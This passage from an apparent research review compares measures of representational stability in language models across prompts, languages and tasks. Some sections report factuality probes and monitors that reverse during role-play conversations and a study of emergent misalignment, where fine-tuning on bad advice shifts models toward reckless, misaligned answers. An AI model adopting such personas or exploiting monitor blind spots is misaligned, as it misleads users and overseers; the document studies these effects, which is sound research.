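- When prompt A asked whether there were any people, translation turned "yes" into a number. The number matched the reference for four of the five images with people, but "no" stayed "no".
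- When prompt A asked for the capital of France, translation replaced "Paris" with "two", even though the reference answers for the seven images ranged from zero to ten. Adding rotation and uniform scaling made the number depend on the image, and it matched the reference for five of seven images.

In these examples, the shared shift sets the task, counting, and the differences between items supply the answer. After an irrelevant question, those differences need to be realigned before the later layers can use them.

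The test changes the hidden state of only one token at one layer. Later layers can still attend to the words of prompt A, so even the real hidden state from prompt B may not produce the answer that prompt B would. Cheng and Kriegeskorte call the result with this real state an upper bound, but a fitted map could exceed it, for example by averaging out noise. The behavioural results also cover only open-ended target questions, whose answers were scored automatically using keyword lists.

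### Do words move together or separately?

Hu and colleagues stress that a new template moves each word in its own direction, and report that the first principal component of the movements explains only 7 to 15% of their variance. This does not necessarily contradict the translation result, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean movement first. The figure then describes what remains after the translation is removed.

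The translation is large. Individual movements were at angles of 38 to 50 degrees to the average movement, so if every word moved equally far, the average movement would account for roughly 40 to 60% of the squared change (the squared cosine of the angle). The word-specific part is also partly systematic, since more concrete words moved in directions closer to the average, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and angle.

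Token position may explain some of the remaining difference in emphasis. Hu and colleagues recorded at the word itself, where its meaning should matter most, while Cheng and Kriegeskorte recorded at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

### Factuality over a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction in one context and followed it through others. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and recorded the hidden state at the answer token, once with "Yes" and once with "No". A logistic regression then learned to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. If φ(q, a) is its score for answer a to question q, the margin is

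$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\varphi(q, a^+) - \varphi(q, a^-)\right]$$

where $a^+$ is the factual answer and $a^-$ the other one. A negative margin means that the direction has reversed.

In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and the conversation included two questions with wrong answers. The margin on held-out science questions became negative. The direction could have been tracking the answer the situation called for, which is usually the factual one, so the researchers refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training data. The refitted direction had to identify the factual answer with or without the instruction.

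The refitted direction still reversed in longer conversations. One was about whether the model is conscious, and in the other the model makes increasingly extravagant claims about chakras. The margin for generic questions stayed positive, while the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's accuracy changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
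|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Generic and relevant questions can overlap. The study classifies questions about the model's identity as generic, but accuracy on them fell to 63.3% after the chakras conversation, in which the model ends up describing itself as a god.

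The researchers replayed both conversations from existing scripts, as though Gemma had written them. They then reran the consciousness conversation with the same user messages but let Gemma write its own replies, and found similar reversals. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories changed it much less. The researchers conclude that the direction follows the role the model is playing, and the swings during the argument are good evidence for this. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12B model and mostly absent in the 4B model.

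The margin doesn't change when the scores for both answers shift by the same amount. If the scores for a factual and a non-factual answer move from 3 and −3 to −1 and −7, the margin is still 6, but a monitor with a threshold of zero labels both answers non-factual. The consciousness conversation moved scores for all answers somewhat towards non-factual, so a study of probes should report the scores as well as the margin.

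The effect of steering also varied between conversations. A vector that made "yes" more likely in an empty context made it less likely after the chakras conversation, but more likely after the one about consciousness. This vector came from the token before the answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether the factuality direction itself affects behaviour. The study covers only a few conversations.

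### Is there a direction that doesn't reverse?

Even if one fitted direction reverses, another may be stable. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe for Llama-3.3-70B trained on one kind of inverted lying did worse than chance on other kinds of truth, with an AUC of about 0.28. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each of them. The corresponding test for Gemma would be to add long conversations to the training data.

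A probe's predictions can also reverse depending on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes classified almost all similar statements correctly and almost all negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", incorrectly. At layer 7, a direction whose meaning flips with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for a direction that works for both kinds of statement. By the middle layers, the direction that works for both dominated, and the probes were accurate on both.

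Because of this early-layer problem, results from a single layer are weak evidence about whether a truth direction is stable. The problem can't explain the reversals in Gemma, though, which persisted through the later layers. Poulis and colleagues also found that asking the model to judge correctness changed the directions the probes learned and could improve how well the probes transferred to other factual tasks.

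### Which reversals the three measures would detect

Lampinen and colleagues didn't calculate canonical correlations, subspace overlaps or RSA, but we can use a simple model to predict what these measures would have shown. In this model, each item is a question with one of its two answers, and its hidden state is recorded in an empty context and again after a conversation. The hidden states have ten uncorrelated components with equal variance, one of which is factuality, scored +1 or −1. The conversation reverses this score for a fraction p of the items, equally often for factual and non-factual answers, and changes nothing else.

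The old and new factuality scores agree on a fraction 1 − p of the items and disagree on the rest, so their correlation is 1 − 2p. No other component helps predict the old score, because that would require multiplying factuality by the question's topic, which a linear readout can't do. One canonical correlation is therefore |1 − 2p| and the other nine are 1.

For CKA, what matters is the factuality component's share w of the sum of squared variances:

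$$\text{CKA} = 1 - 4p(1-p)\,w$$

With ten equal components, w is 0.1.

| Items reversed | Factuality score correlated with itself | Lowest canonical correlation | CKA | Subspace overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.925 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 75% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.925 | 1 |
| 100% | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

RSA behaves like CKA here. The distance between two items changes only when one reverses and the other doesn't. Subspace overlap never changes, because reversing signs doesn't affect the variance along the factuality direction.

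Whether the measures detect the reversal therefore depends on the choice of items. All three could give perfect scores if the test included only questions about chakras, which all reverse together, or only generic questions, which don't reverse. The reversal appears only when both kinds are in the same analysis, and even then an average can hide it. With 50 components instead of ten, reversing half the items still leaves a mean canonical correlation of 0.98.

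As with the earlier sign reversal, the best check is the fixed direction's correlation with itself, shown in the second column of the table. Calculating it separately for each group of questions shows which groups have reversed.

### Instructions and worked examples

A prompt can specify a task with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", or with a few solved examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the two using function vectors. A function vector is a task-specific vector that makes a model perform the task when added to its hidden state. The researchers built one in three steps:

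1. Average each attention head's output at the last token over many prompts for the task.
2. Insert each average into an uninformative prompt and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes.
3. Add up the averages from the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks.

In the best models, function vectors derived from instructions raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50%. But the top 20 attention heads selected using instructions mostly differed from those selected using examples. The two sets shared only 7 heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. The heads selected using short and long instructions were nearly the same.

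Four shared heads is still more than chance, since Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 on average. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt activate partly overlapping mechanisms, but acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method misses.

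In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) translated each attention head's output into the words it most promotes and looked for heads whose words name the task. For a question about Japan's capital, one such head promotes "cities". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompts with instructions and prompts with examples shared 73% of these heads on average. Inserting the heads' average outputs into a bare query, such as "Japan:", had similar effects whichever kind of prompt the averages came from, while outputs from a related task did not have this effect.

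The two studies tested the same model on similarly simple tasks, so the most likely reason for their different results is how they selected heads. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the answer and kept 20. Yang and colleagues kept every head whose top ten words included one naming the task in at least 10% of the prompts. A head can meet this lenient criterion without affecting the answer much. The shared heads recovered 10% of performance on some tasks and 90% on others, so much of the performance on some tasks could depend on mechanisms specific to one kind of prompt.

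Both studies average over queries, so they compare translations, the constant shifts in the representation that are the same for Japan, Chile and France. At the layer where a function vector enters the hidden state, centring would remove it completely. GCCA, subspace overlap and RSA could therefore all give perfect stability scores between instructions and examples at that layer, even if the two function vectors were orthogonal.

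### Averaged embeddings and longer contexts

If prompts reorganise hidden states around the task, a relevant prompt should make the task's labels easier to predict from those states. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) tested this with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* They placed relevant instructions, irrelevant instructions or random words around texts and trained a new probe on the embeddings from each prompt. The prompt's relevance did not consistently predict how well the probe performed, and random words sometimes helped.

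A refitted probe can undo any translation and most invertible linear changes, so it could miss the reorganisation that Cheng and Kriegeskorte found. That explanation is incomplete because Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also measured how well clusters of embeddings matched the labels, and this measure depends on the distances between embeddings. For film reviews in BERT's second-to-last layer, the score was 88.72 with sentiment prompts and 88.66 with random words, a difference smaller than the standard deviations.

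Token position is a more convincing explanation. Most of these embeddings average over all the tokens, including those of the prompt. If a relevant prompt mainly changes the representation of the last token in a 100-token text, averaging divides that change by 100. The models are also much smaller and older than those in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's study, and none had instruction tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of position from that of the model.

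One of their controls does agree with the translation result. They encoded the prompt and the text separately and averaged the two embeddings, which adds the same vector to every text's embedding. On comments labelled for toxicity, the probe scored 60.47 without a prompt and 60.47 to 60.49 with one.

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of context instead of the instruction. They treated the hidden states of successive tokens in Gemma 2 27B as a path and measured the angle at each step. In one task, the model read a random walk on a 6 × 6 grid of words and predicted which word could come next. As the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the path through new test sequences became straighter, its effective dimensionality fell, and the model's predictions improved.

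The path did not straighten in the same way when the model learned from solved examples. In the country–capital task, the path through the answers was no straighter after eight examples than at the start, although the path through the repeated "A:" template did become straighter. In a riddle task, the answer path became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models learn from context in several ways, but they did not test whether straightening causes better predictions.

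Xu and colleagues' finding that RSA rises with more demonstrations is compatible with this. RSA compares different items at one token position, whereas straightening compares successive tokens within one text, and either can change without the other. Translation, rotation and uniform scaling preserve the angles along a path, so the straightening on the grid must involve a change of shape. Applying RSA to the test tokens, with and without the long context, could detect that change.

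A single token position can also miss the task representation. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that models don't always condense a task into the hidden state of one token, particularly when the task requires tracking a changing state or combines distinct subtasks. For such tasks, low similarity at the last token could mean that the shared information is spread over other tokens. Recording hidden states for the same items and prompts at the word itself, the last prompt token and the answer would separate the effect of position from the effect of the prompt.

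## Evidence across datasets, tasks and languages

Subspaces fitted on different datasets can overlap hundreds of times more than random subspaces. This is weak evidence that a particular concept is stable, because subspaces for something as generic as writing style can overlap even more. Studies that pair the contexts, using translations or problems with the same answer, give clearer evidence.

### Working without paired items

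GCCA and RSA require matching inputs, so they can't directly compare a set of medical questions with a set of coding problems. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023), which tracks linguistic information in a language model during training, avoids SVCCA and PWCCA for the same reason. It trains a probe for each task and measures the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by the probes' weights, which doesn't require matching inputs.

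The paper treats these angles as a measure of how much information is relevant to both tasks. However, they can miss shared information that the network stores more than once. Suppose two activations are always equal. If one task's probe reads the first and another's reads the second, the overlap is 0 even though both probes read the same values. (A ridge penalty would avoid this by making each probe use both activations equally.)

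Researchers can also create paired rows by averaging within categories. If film reviews and news comments are labeled with the same eight emotions, averaging the hidden states for each emotion within each dataset gives two matrices with eight matching rows. Comparing them assumes that "anger" means the same thing in both datasets and that nothing else varies with the label. If angry texts are longer in both, the effect of length will look like shared emotional structure.

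Eight rows are also very few. After centring, they span at most seven dimensions. If they span all seven in either dataset, every canonical correlation is 1. If each dataset has a participation ratio of 4, chance CKA is 4/7, or 0.57. The chance level for RSA is still zero, but eight rows give only 28 distances to compare.

Translation keeps one row per text, so it allows much larger samples. This approach relies on the translated text having the same meaning as the original. Translation also preserves names, numbers and approximate length, any of which can raise the score.

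### Readout subspaces for benchmarks

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, compared 50 models from six families on three benchmarks: MMLU (academic and professional subjects), MedQA (medical exams) and AGIEval (admission and qualification exams). For each model and benchmark, they found what they call the readout subspace, the low-dimensional subspace that linearly separates correct from incorrect answers. Within a benchmark, the similarity between different models' readout subspaces reached 0.87, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. Between benchmarks, the readout subspaces were nearly orthogonal. They conclude that the benchmark, not the model, determines the readout geometry.

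Principal angles can't compare subspaces from different model families, so Kim and Lee use a coordinate-invariant score called Gram cosine. The standard way to compute such a score is to project the same questions onto each model's subspace, make a table of the dot products between questions (a Gram matrix) for each model, and take the cosine similarity of the two tables. Apart from centring, this is linear CKA restricted to the two subspaces.

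If the tables do run over questions, much of the agreement within a benchmark could arise because every model gets the same questions and every readout is fitted to the same correct answers. Suppose each readout gives one number per answer option and correlates at 0.966 with the correct labels. If two readouts have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.966², or 0.93. Gram cosine squares this, which gives 0.87. When activations outnumber questions, a probe can easily fit labels this closely on its training questions, but it rarely does so on held-out ones.

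Random subspaces don't control for this. A better baseline would fit both models' readouts to the same shuffled labels, so that any agreement would come from the questions and the fitting procedure.

The similarity between benchmarks, by contrast, may be artificially low. If each table covers only its own benchmark's questions, row 1 of the MMLU table has no counterpart in the MedQA table, and the score will be close to chance whatever the subspaces have in common. Near-orthogonality is informative only if both readouts were applied to the same questions. Kim and Lee also claim that the degree of overlap depends on the benchmarks' cognitive demands, but three pairs of benchmarks are weak evidence for this.

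Directions from different benchmarks can be compared directly within a single model because they share the same axes. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares directions that separate correct from incorrect answers on school science questions, biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Across five models, no pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were below 0.17 in absolute value. The paper describes the directions as near-independent.

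Whether these values count as low depends on the comparison. In a model with 1,536 activations, a cosine of 0.17 gives an overlap of 0.03, which is 44 times the chance level for single directions. A cosine of 0.31 gives nearly 150 times chance. Other studies cite similar ratios as evidence of sharing. The missing comparison is between each direction and the same direction refitted on different questions. That agreement can be surprisingly poor. It was as low as 0.33 for the refusal subspaces that Sharma and colleagues resampled.

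### Differences in answer format

Benchmarks differ in format as well as content, and format alone can make representations nearly orthogonal. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The vectors from the two formats were nearly orthogonal, even though they caused the models to perform the task. A second kind of vector, which they built from other attention heads, was more stable.

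A readout can fail after an even smaller change, when only the words the model must respond with are different. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) tests this with readouts of whether a model judges an answer correct. When "No" meant "correct", the original readout's AUC averaged 0.595, close to guessing. A readout refitted on the new wording reached 0.798, so the information was still there. Isolating the judgement from the response wording raised the original readout's AUC to 0.768, so most of the loss came from the wording and was avoidable.

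MMLU, MedQA and AGIEval consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, so their formats differ less than those in Opiełka and colleagues' comparison, though the number of options, the length of the questions and the instructions can still vary. MMLU covers many subjects, which makes it possible to separate format from content. Content matters more if the readout for MMLU's medicine questions is closer to MedQA's than to the readout for MMLU's history questions, while the opposite result would mean that format or some other property of the benchmark matters more.

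Readouts can be specific to a benchmark even when most of the variance is shared. *DecodeShare* (2026) pools hidden states from many tasks, keeps enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance, and looks for components that several tasks use. The subspace from a few tasks overlaps strongly with the subspace from all tasks, and the overlap rises as more tasks are added. Some of that rise is guaranteed because the full pool contains the smaller one. Comparing two pools with no tasks in common would avoid this.

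The criterion for sharing in *DecodeShare* is also lenient, because a component needs to hold only 0.1% of a task's variance to count as used by that task. If a task's variance were spread evenly over 500 components, each would hold 0.2% and pass. The paper does test the number of shared components against a null distribution, which matters more when the threshold is this low.

### Persona subspaces in four domains

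*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct represents a reckless speaker in the same way in code, medicine, finance and sport. The model processes each response twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as cautious. The response tokens are identical, so the difference in hidden states reflects the description of the speaker. The study averages this difference over the response, stacks the results for different pairs of prompts, and keeps the top four directions in each domain.

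It builds style and topic subspaces the same way, with 12 variants of each contrast. It then combines the domains into a shared eight-dimensional "core" for each type of contrast.

| Comparison | Overlap | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, between domains | 0.513 | 0.00078 |
| Style, between domains | 0.801 | 0.00078 |
| Persona core with style core | 0.182 | 0.0016 |
| Persona core with topic core | 0.097 | 0.0016 |

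The overlap for persona was consistent, ranging from 0.479 to 0.545 across the six pairs of domains. This is not evidence of a special persona structure, although it looks strong when compared only with random subspaces. Style, the control, overlapped more, and a permutation test did not show that persona was shared more than the other contrasts.

Style probably scores high because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine as in code. The same effect may raise the persona score. If the same descriptions of the speaker precede the responses in every domain, later tokens can attend to those words, so some of the overlap may come from the words themselves. Using different descriptions in each domain would test this.

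Most of the persona core still lies outside the style core, since an overlap of 0.182 between the two eight-dimensional cores is equivalent to sharing about one and a half directions. But overlap counts all eight directions equally. If the strongest persona direction held 70% of the squared difference between reckless and cautious speakers and lay inside the style core, most of the signal would be stylistic despite the low overlap. Weighting the directions by their strength, as the alignment index does, would show whether this is the case.

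The matched controls therefore weaken the conclusion that the domains share an unusual persona structure. The domains do share a persona contrast, but they share other contrasts too. The persona directions are mostly different from those for style and topic.

The study also compared three published versions of the model that had been fine-tuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After removing the component common to all hidden-state changes, it found that the three models' changes scored 0.90 on an index of shared direction. Random adapters (small sets of added weights) matched to the real ones scored 0.11 after the same processing. This is a fairer baseline than the theoretical chance level of 0.014 because the processing itself creates some agreement.

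The sharing also affected behaviour. Training on bad financial advice raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to medical questions, relative to aligned ones, by 51 on average, while training on bad medical advice raised it for financial questions by only 11. A symmetric measure such as subspace overlap can't capture this asymmetry. All these results come from one 14B model.

### One addition mechanism for four tasks

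Different problems can be paired by the result a model computes to solve them. "6 + 8 =" and "What month is six months after August?" have no words in common, but both can lead a model to compute 14. *Arithmetic in the Wild* uses this pairing to test whether Llama-3.1-8B does addition in the same subspace for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to fit subspaces separately for each task, at the last token of the prompt. The subspaces for the final answer had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and addition. After layer 18, patching these subspaces from one prompt to another of the same task produced the intended answer in 85 to 98% of tests. Around layers 16 to 20, the mean cosine of the principal angles between different tasks' subspaces rose well above the average for 1,000 pairs of random subspaces.

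That random control is probably too weak, because the search started from directions inside the leading principal components, which accounted for at least 90% of the variance. If the tasks shared 200 such components, two random 16-dimensional subspaces within them would have an average overlap of 0.08, compared with 0.004 in the full space.

Patching between tasks gives much better evidence. The researchers took the hidden state from an addition problem and patched it into a months question, within the combined subspace of both tasks. Patching from "6 + 8 =" should make the model answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. At layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for each of the three calendar and clock tasks. For months, it gave the predicted answer about as often as it answered ordinary questions correctly.

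The reverse patch, from months to addition, made the model output the sum in over 60% of tests, if we include answers that were exactly 100 too high. The answer March can come from a sum of 3 or 15, and the patched model output different numbers for the two. So the hidden state at this layer holds the sum, before the model converts it to a month. When the model had named the wrong month, patching still revealed the correct sum in 63% of tests.

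Successful patching shows that the model can use information written during the first task to perform the second, which overlap alone can't establish. It doesn't show that the two tasks' subspaces coincide, because the combined subspace includes both tasks' directions.

Weekdays show how subspace overlap can differ from the transfer of a frozen probe. Patching from weekdays to addition worked only after the researchers allowed for a shift of four, with Monday acting as 5 instead of 1. They say they don't fully understand this numbering. Such a shift moves the sums within the shared subspace, so it needn't lower the overlap, but a frozen probe for sums would give the wrong number for every weekday question.

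The tasks also share individual neurons. The researchers identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 feed-forward network that write strongly to the addition subspace. Setting their activations to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. With one exception, the neurons that met the same criterion for the other tasks were a subset of these 28. This is strong evidence of shared computation, but only for one model and for problems that involve addition.

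### GCCA across eleven languages

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, used 4,146 image-text pairs and machine-translated the English text into ten other languages. For their main geometric analysis, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each description and compared the averages across languages in InternVL3.5-14B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

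RSA averaged 0.76 in InternVL and 0.77 in Qwen across the 45 language pairs that exclude English. RSA between English and each other language was highest for Spanish, Portuguese and French and lowest for Thai and Hindi. In InternVL, for example, it was 0.79 for Portuguese and 0.63 for Thai.

These scores are far above RSA's chance level of zero, but they don't isolate the meaning of the text. The image was the same in every language, so two items with similar images could have similar hidden states whatever their descriptions said. Running the same analysis on the text alone would show how much the images contribute. Translating the descriptions a second time into the same language and comparing the two versions would provide a ceiling for the cross-language scores.

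Zheng and colleagues also computed RSA from raw cosines, which depend on each language's mean hidden state, or centroid. The table below shows how much the centroids affect cosines between two languages. The centred values come from items not used to estimate the centroids.

| Average cosine between languages | InternVL, raw | InternVL, centred | Qwen, raw | Qwen, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same description | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
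| Different descriptions | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

In Qwen, the raw cosine similarity between unrelated descriptions was 0.81. Centring reduced it to almost zero and widened the gap between matching and unrelated descriptions from 0.09 to 0.69. Recomputing RSA from centred hidden states would therefore be worthwhile.

The same study used MAXVAR GCCA to find what the eleven languages share. It centred each language's activations, kept at most 64 principal components per language and fitted GCCA to all the languages together. The researchers truncated to save computation, but this also prevents the saturation that would otherwise occur because InternVL's language model has more activations (5,120) than there are items.

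With 64 components per language, c = 64/4,145 = 0.0154, and the leading eigenvalue expected by chance is

$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \left(\sqrt{1 - 0.0154} + \sqrt{10 \times 0.0154}\right)^2 = 1.92$$

out of 11. A pattern on which all pairs of languages correlate at 0.5 would have an eigenvalue of 6, so real agreement is easy to distinguish from chance. Between any two unrelated languages, the mean squared canonical correlation would be 0.015 and the largest canonical correlation about 0.25.

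The researchers used a sensible rule to choose the number of shared patterns. They fitted GCCA on half of the items and, for each pattern, found the weakest correlation between any two languages on the other half. They counted a pattern as shared only if this correlation exceeded a threshold computed from shuffled items, which excludes patterns found in only a few similar languages. Fitting on half of the items raises the eigenvalue expected by chance to only about 2.4.

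The threshold is low, however. With 2,073 held-out items, chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.022, and the largest of 3,520 correlations (64 patterns and 55 pairs of languages) would typically be a little under 0.1 by chance. A pattern can therefore pass even if some languages share only about 1% of its variance. Passing the test is good evidence that a pattern is shared, but readers need the correlations themselves to judge how strongly.

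Zheng and colleagues used the GCCA subspace to split each hidden state into shared and non-shared parts. They then weakened the non-shared part as the model described images, while partly protecting directions that responded to the image. In InternVL, this led to a 13.8% reduction in the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image. Changes of the same size along random, shared or image-related directions reduced that share by at most 2.7%, so the separation captured something relevant to the model's behaviour.

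However, the separation may be incomplete. The researchers projected hidden states onto the span of the GCCA weights, which can leave some shared information in the part labelled non-shared.

Whether French and Thai use the same directions is a separate question, which principal angles between their fitted subspaces could answer.

### Language centroids

In InternVL, the centroids that GCCA discards controlled the output language, much as the shift between two prompts can set the task. Zheng and colleagues shifted the hidden states of text tokens in layers 14 to 27 in the direction from the Japanese, Korean or Vietnamese centroid to the English one. All the responses switched to English, and they still mentioned about 54% of the annotated objects in the images.

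The researchers report that this change is about 0.3% of the hidden state's length. If that is the change at each layer, the 14 changes add up in the residual stream to between 4 and 5% by layer 27, unless later layers cancel some of it. That is still small for a change that switches every response to another language.

Adding the opposite vector in layers 29 to 39 restored the original language in 70% of Japanese responses and all Korean and Vietnamese ones. But the responses mentioned only 8% of the annotated objects on average, down from 52% before either change, and over half of the Vietnamese responses were degenerate. Weaker opposite vectors mostly failed to restore the language, and a stronger one reduced the share of objects mentioned to almost zero.
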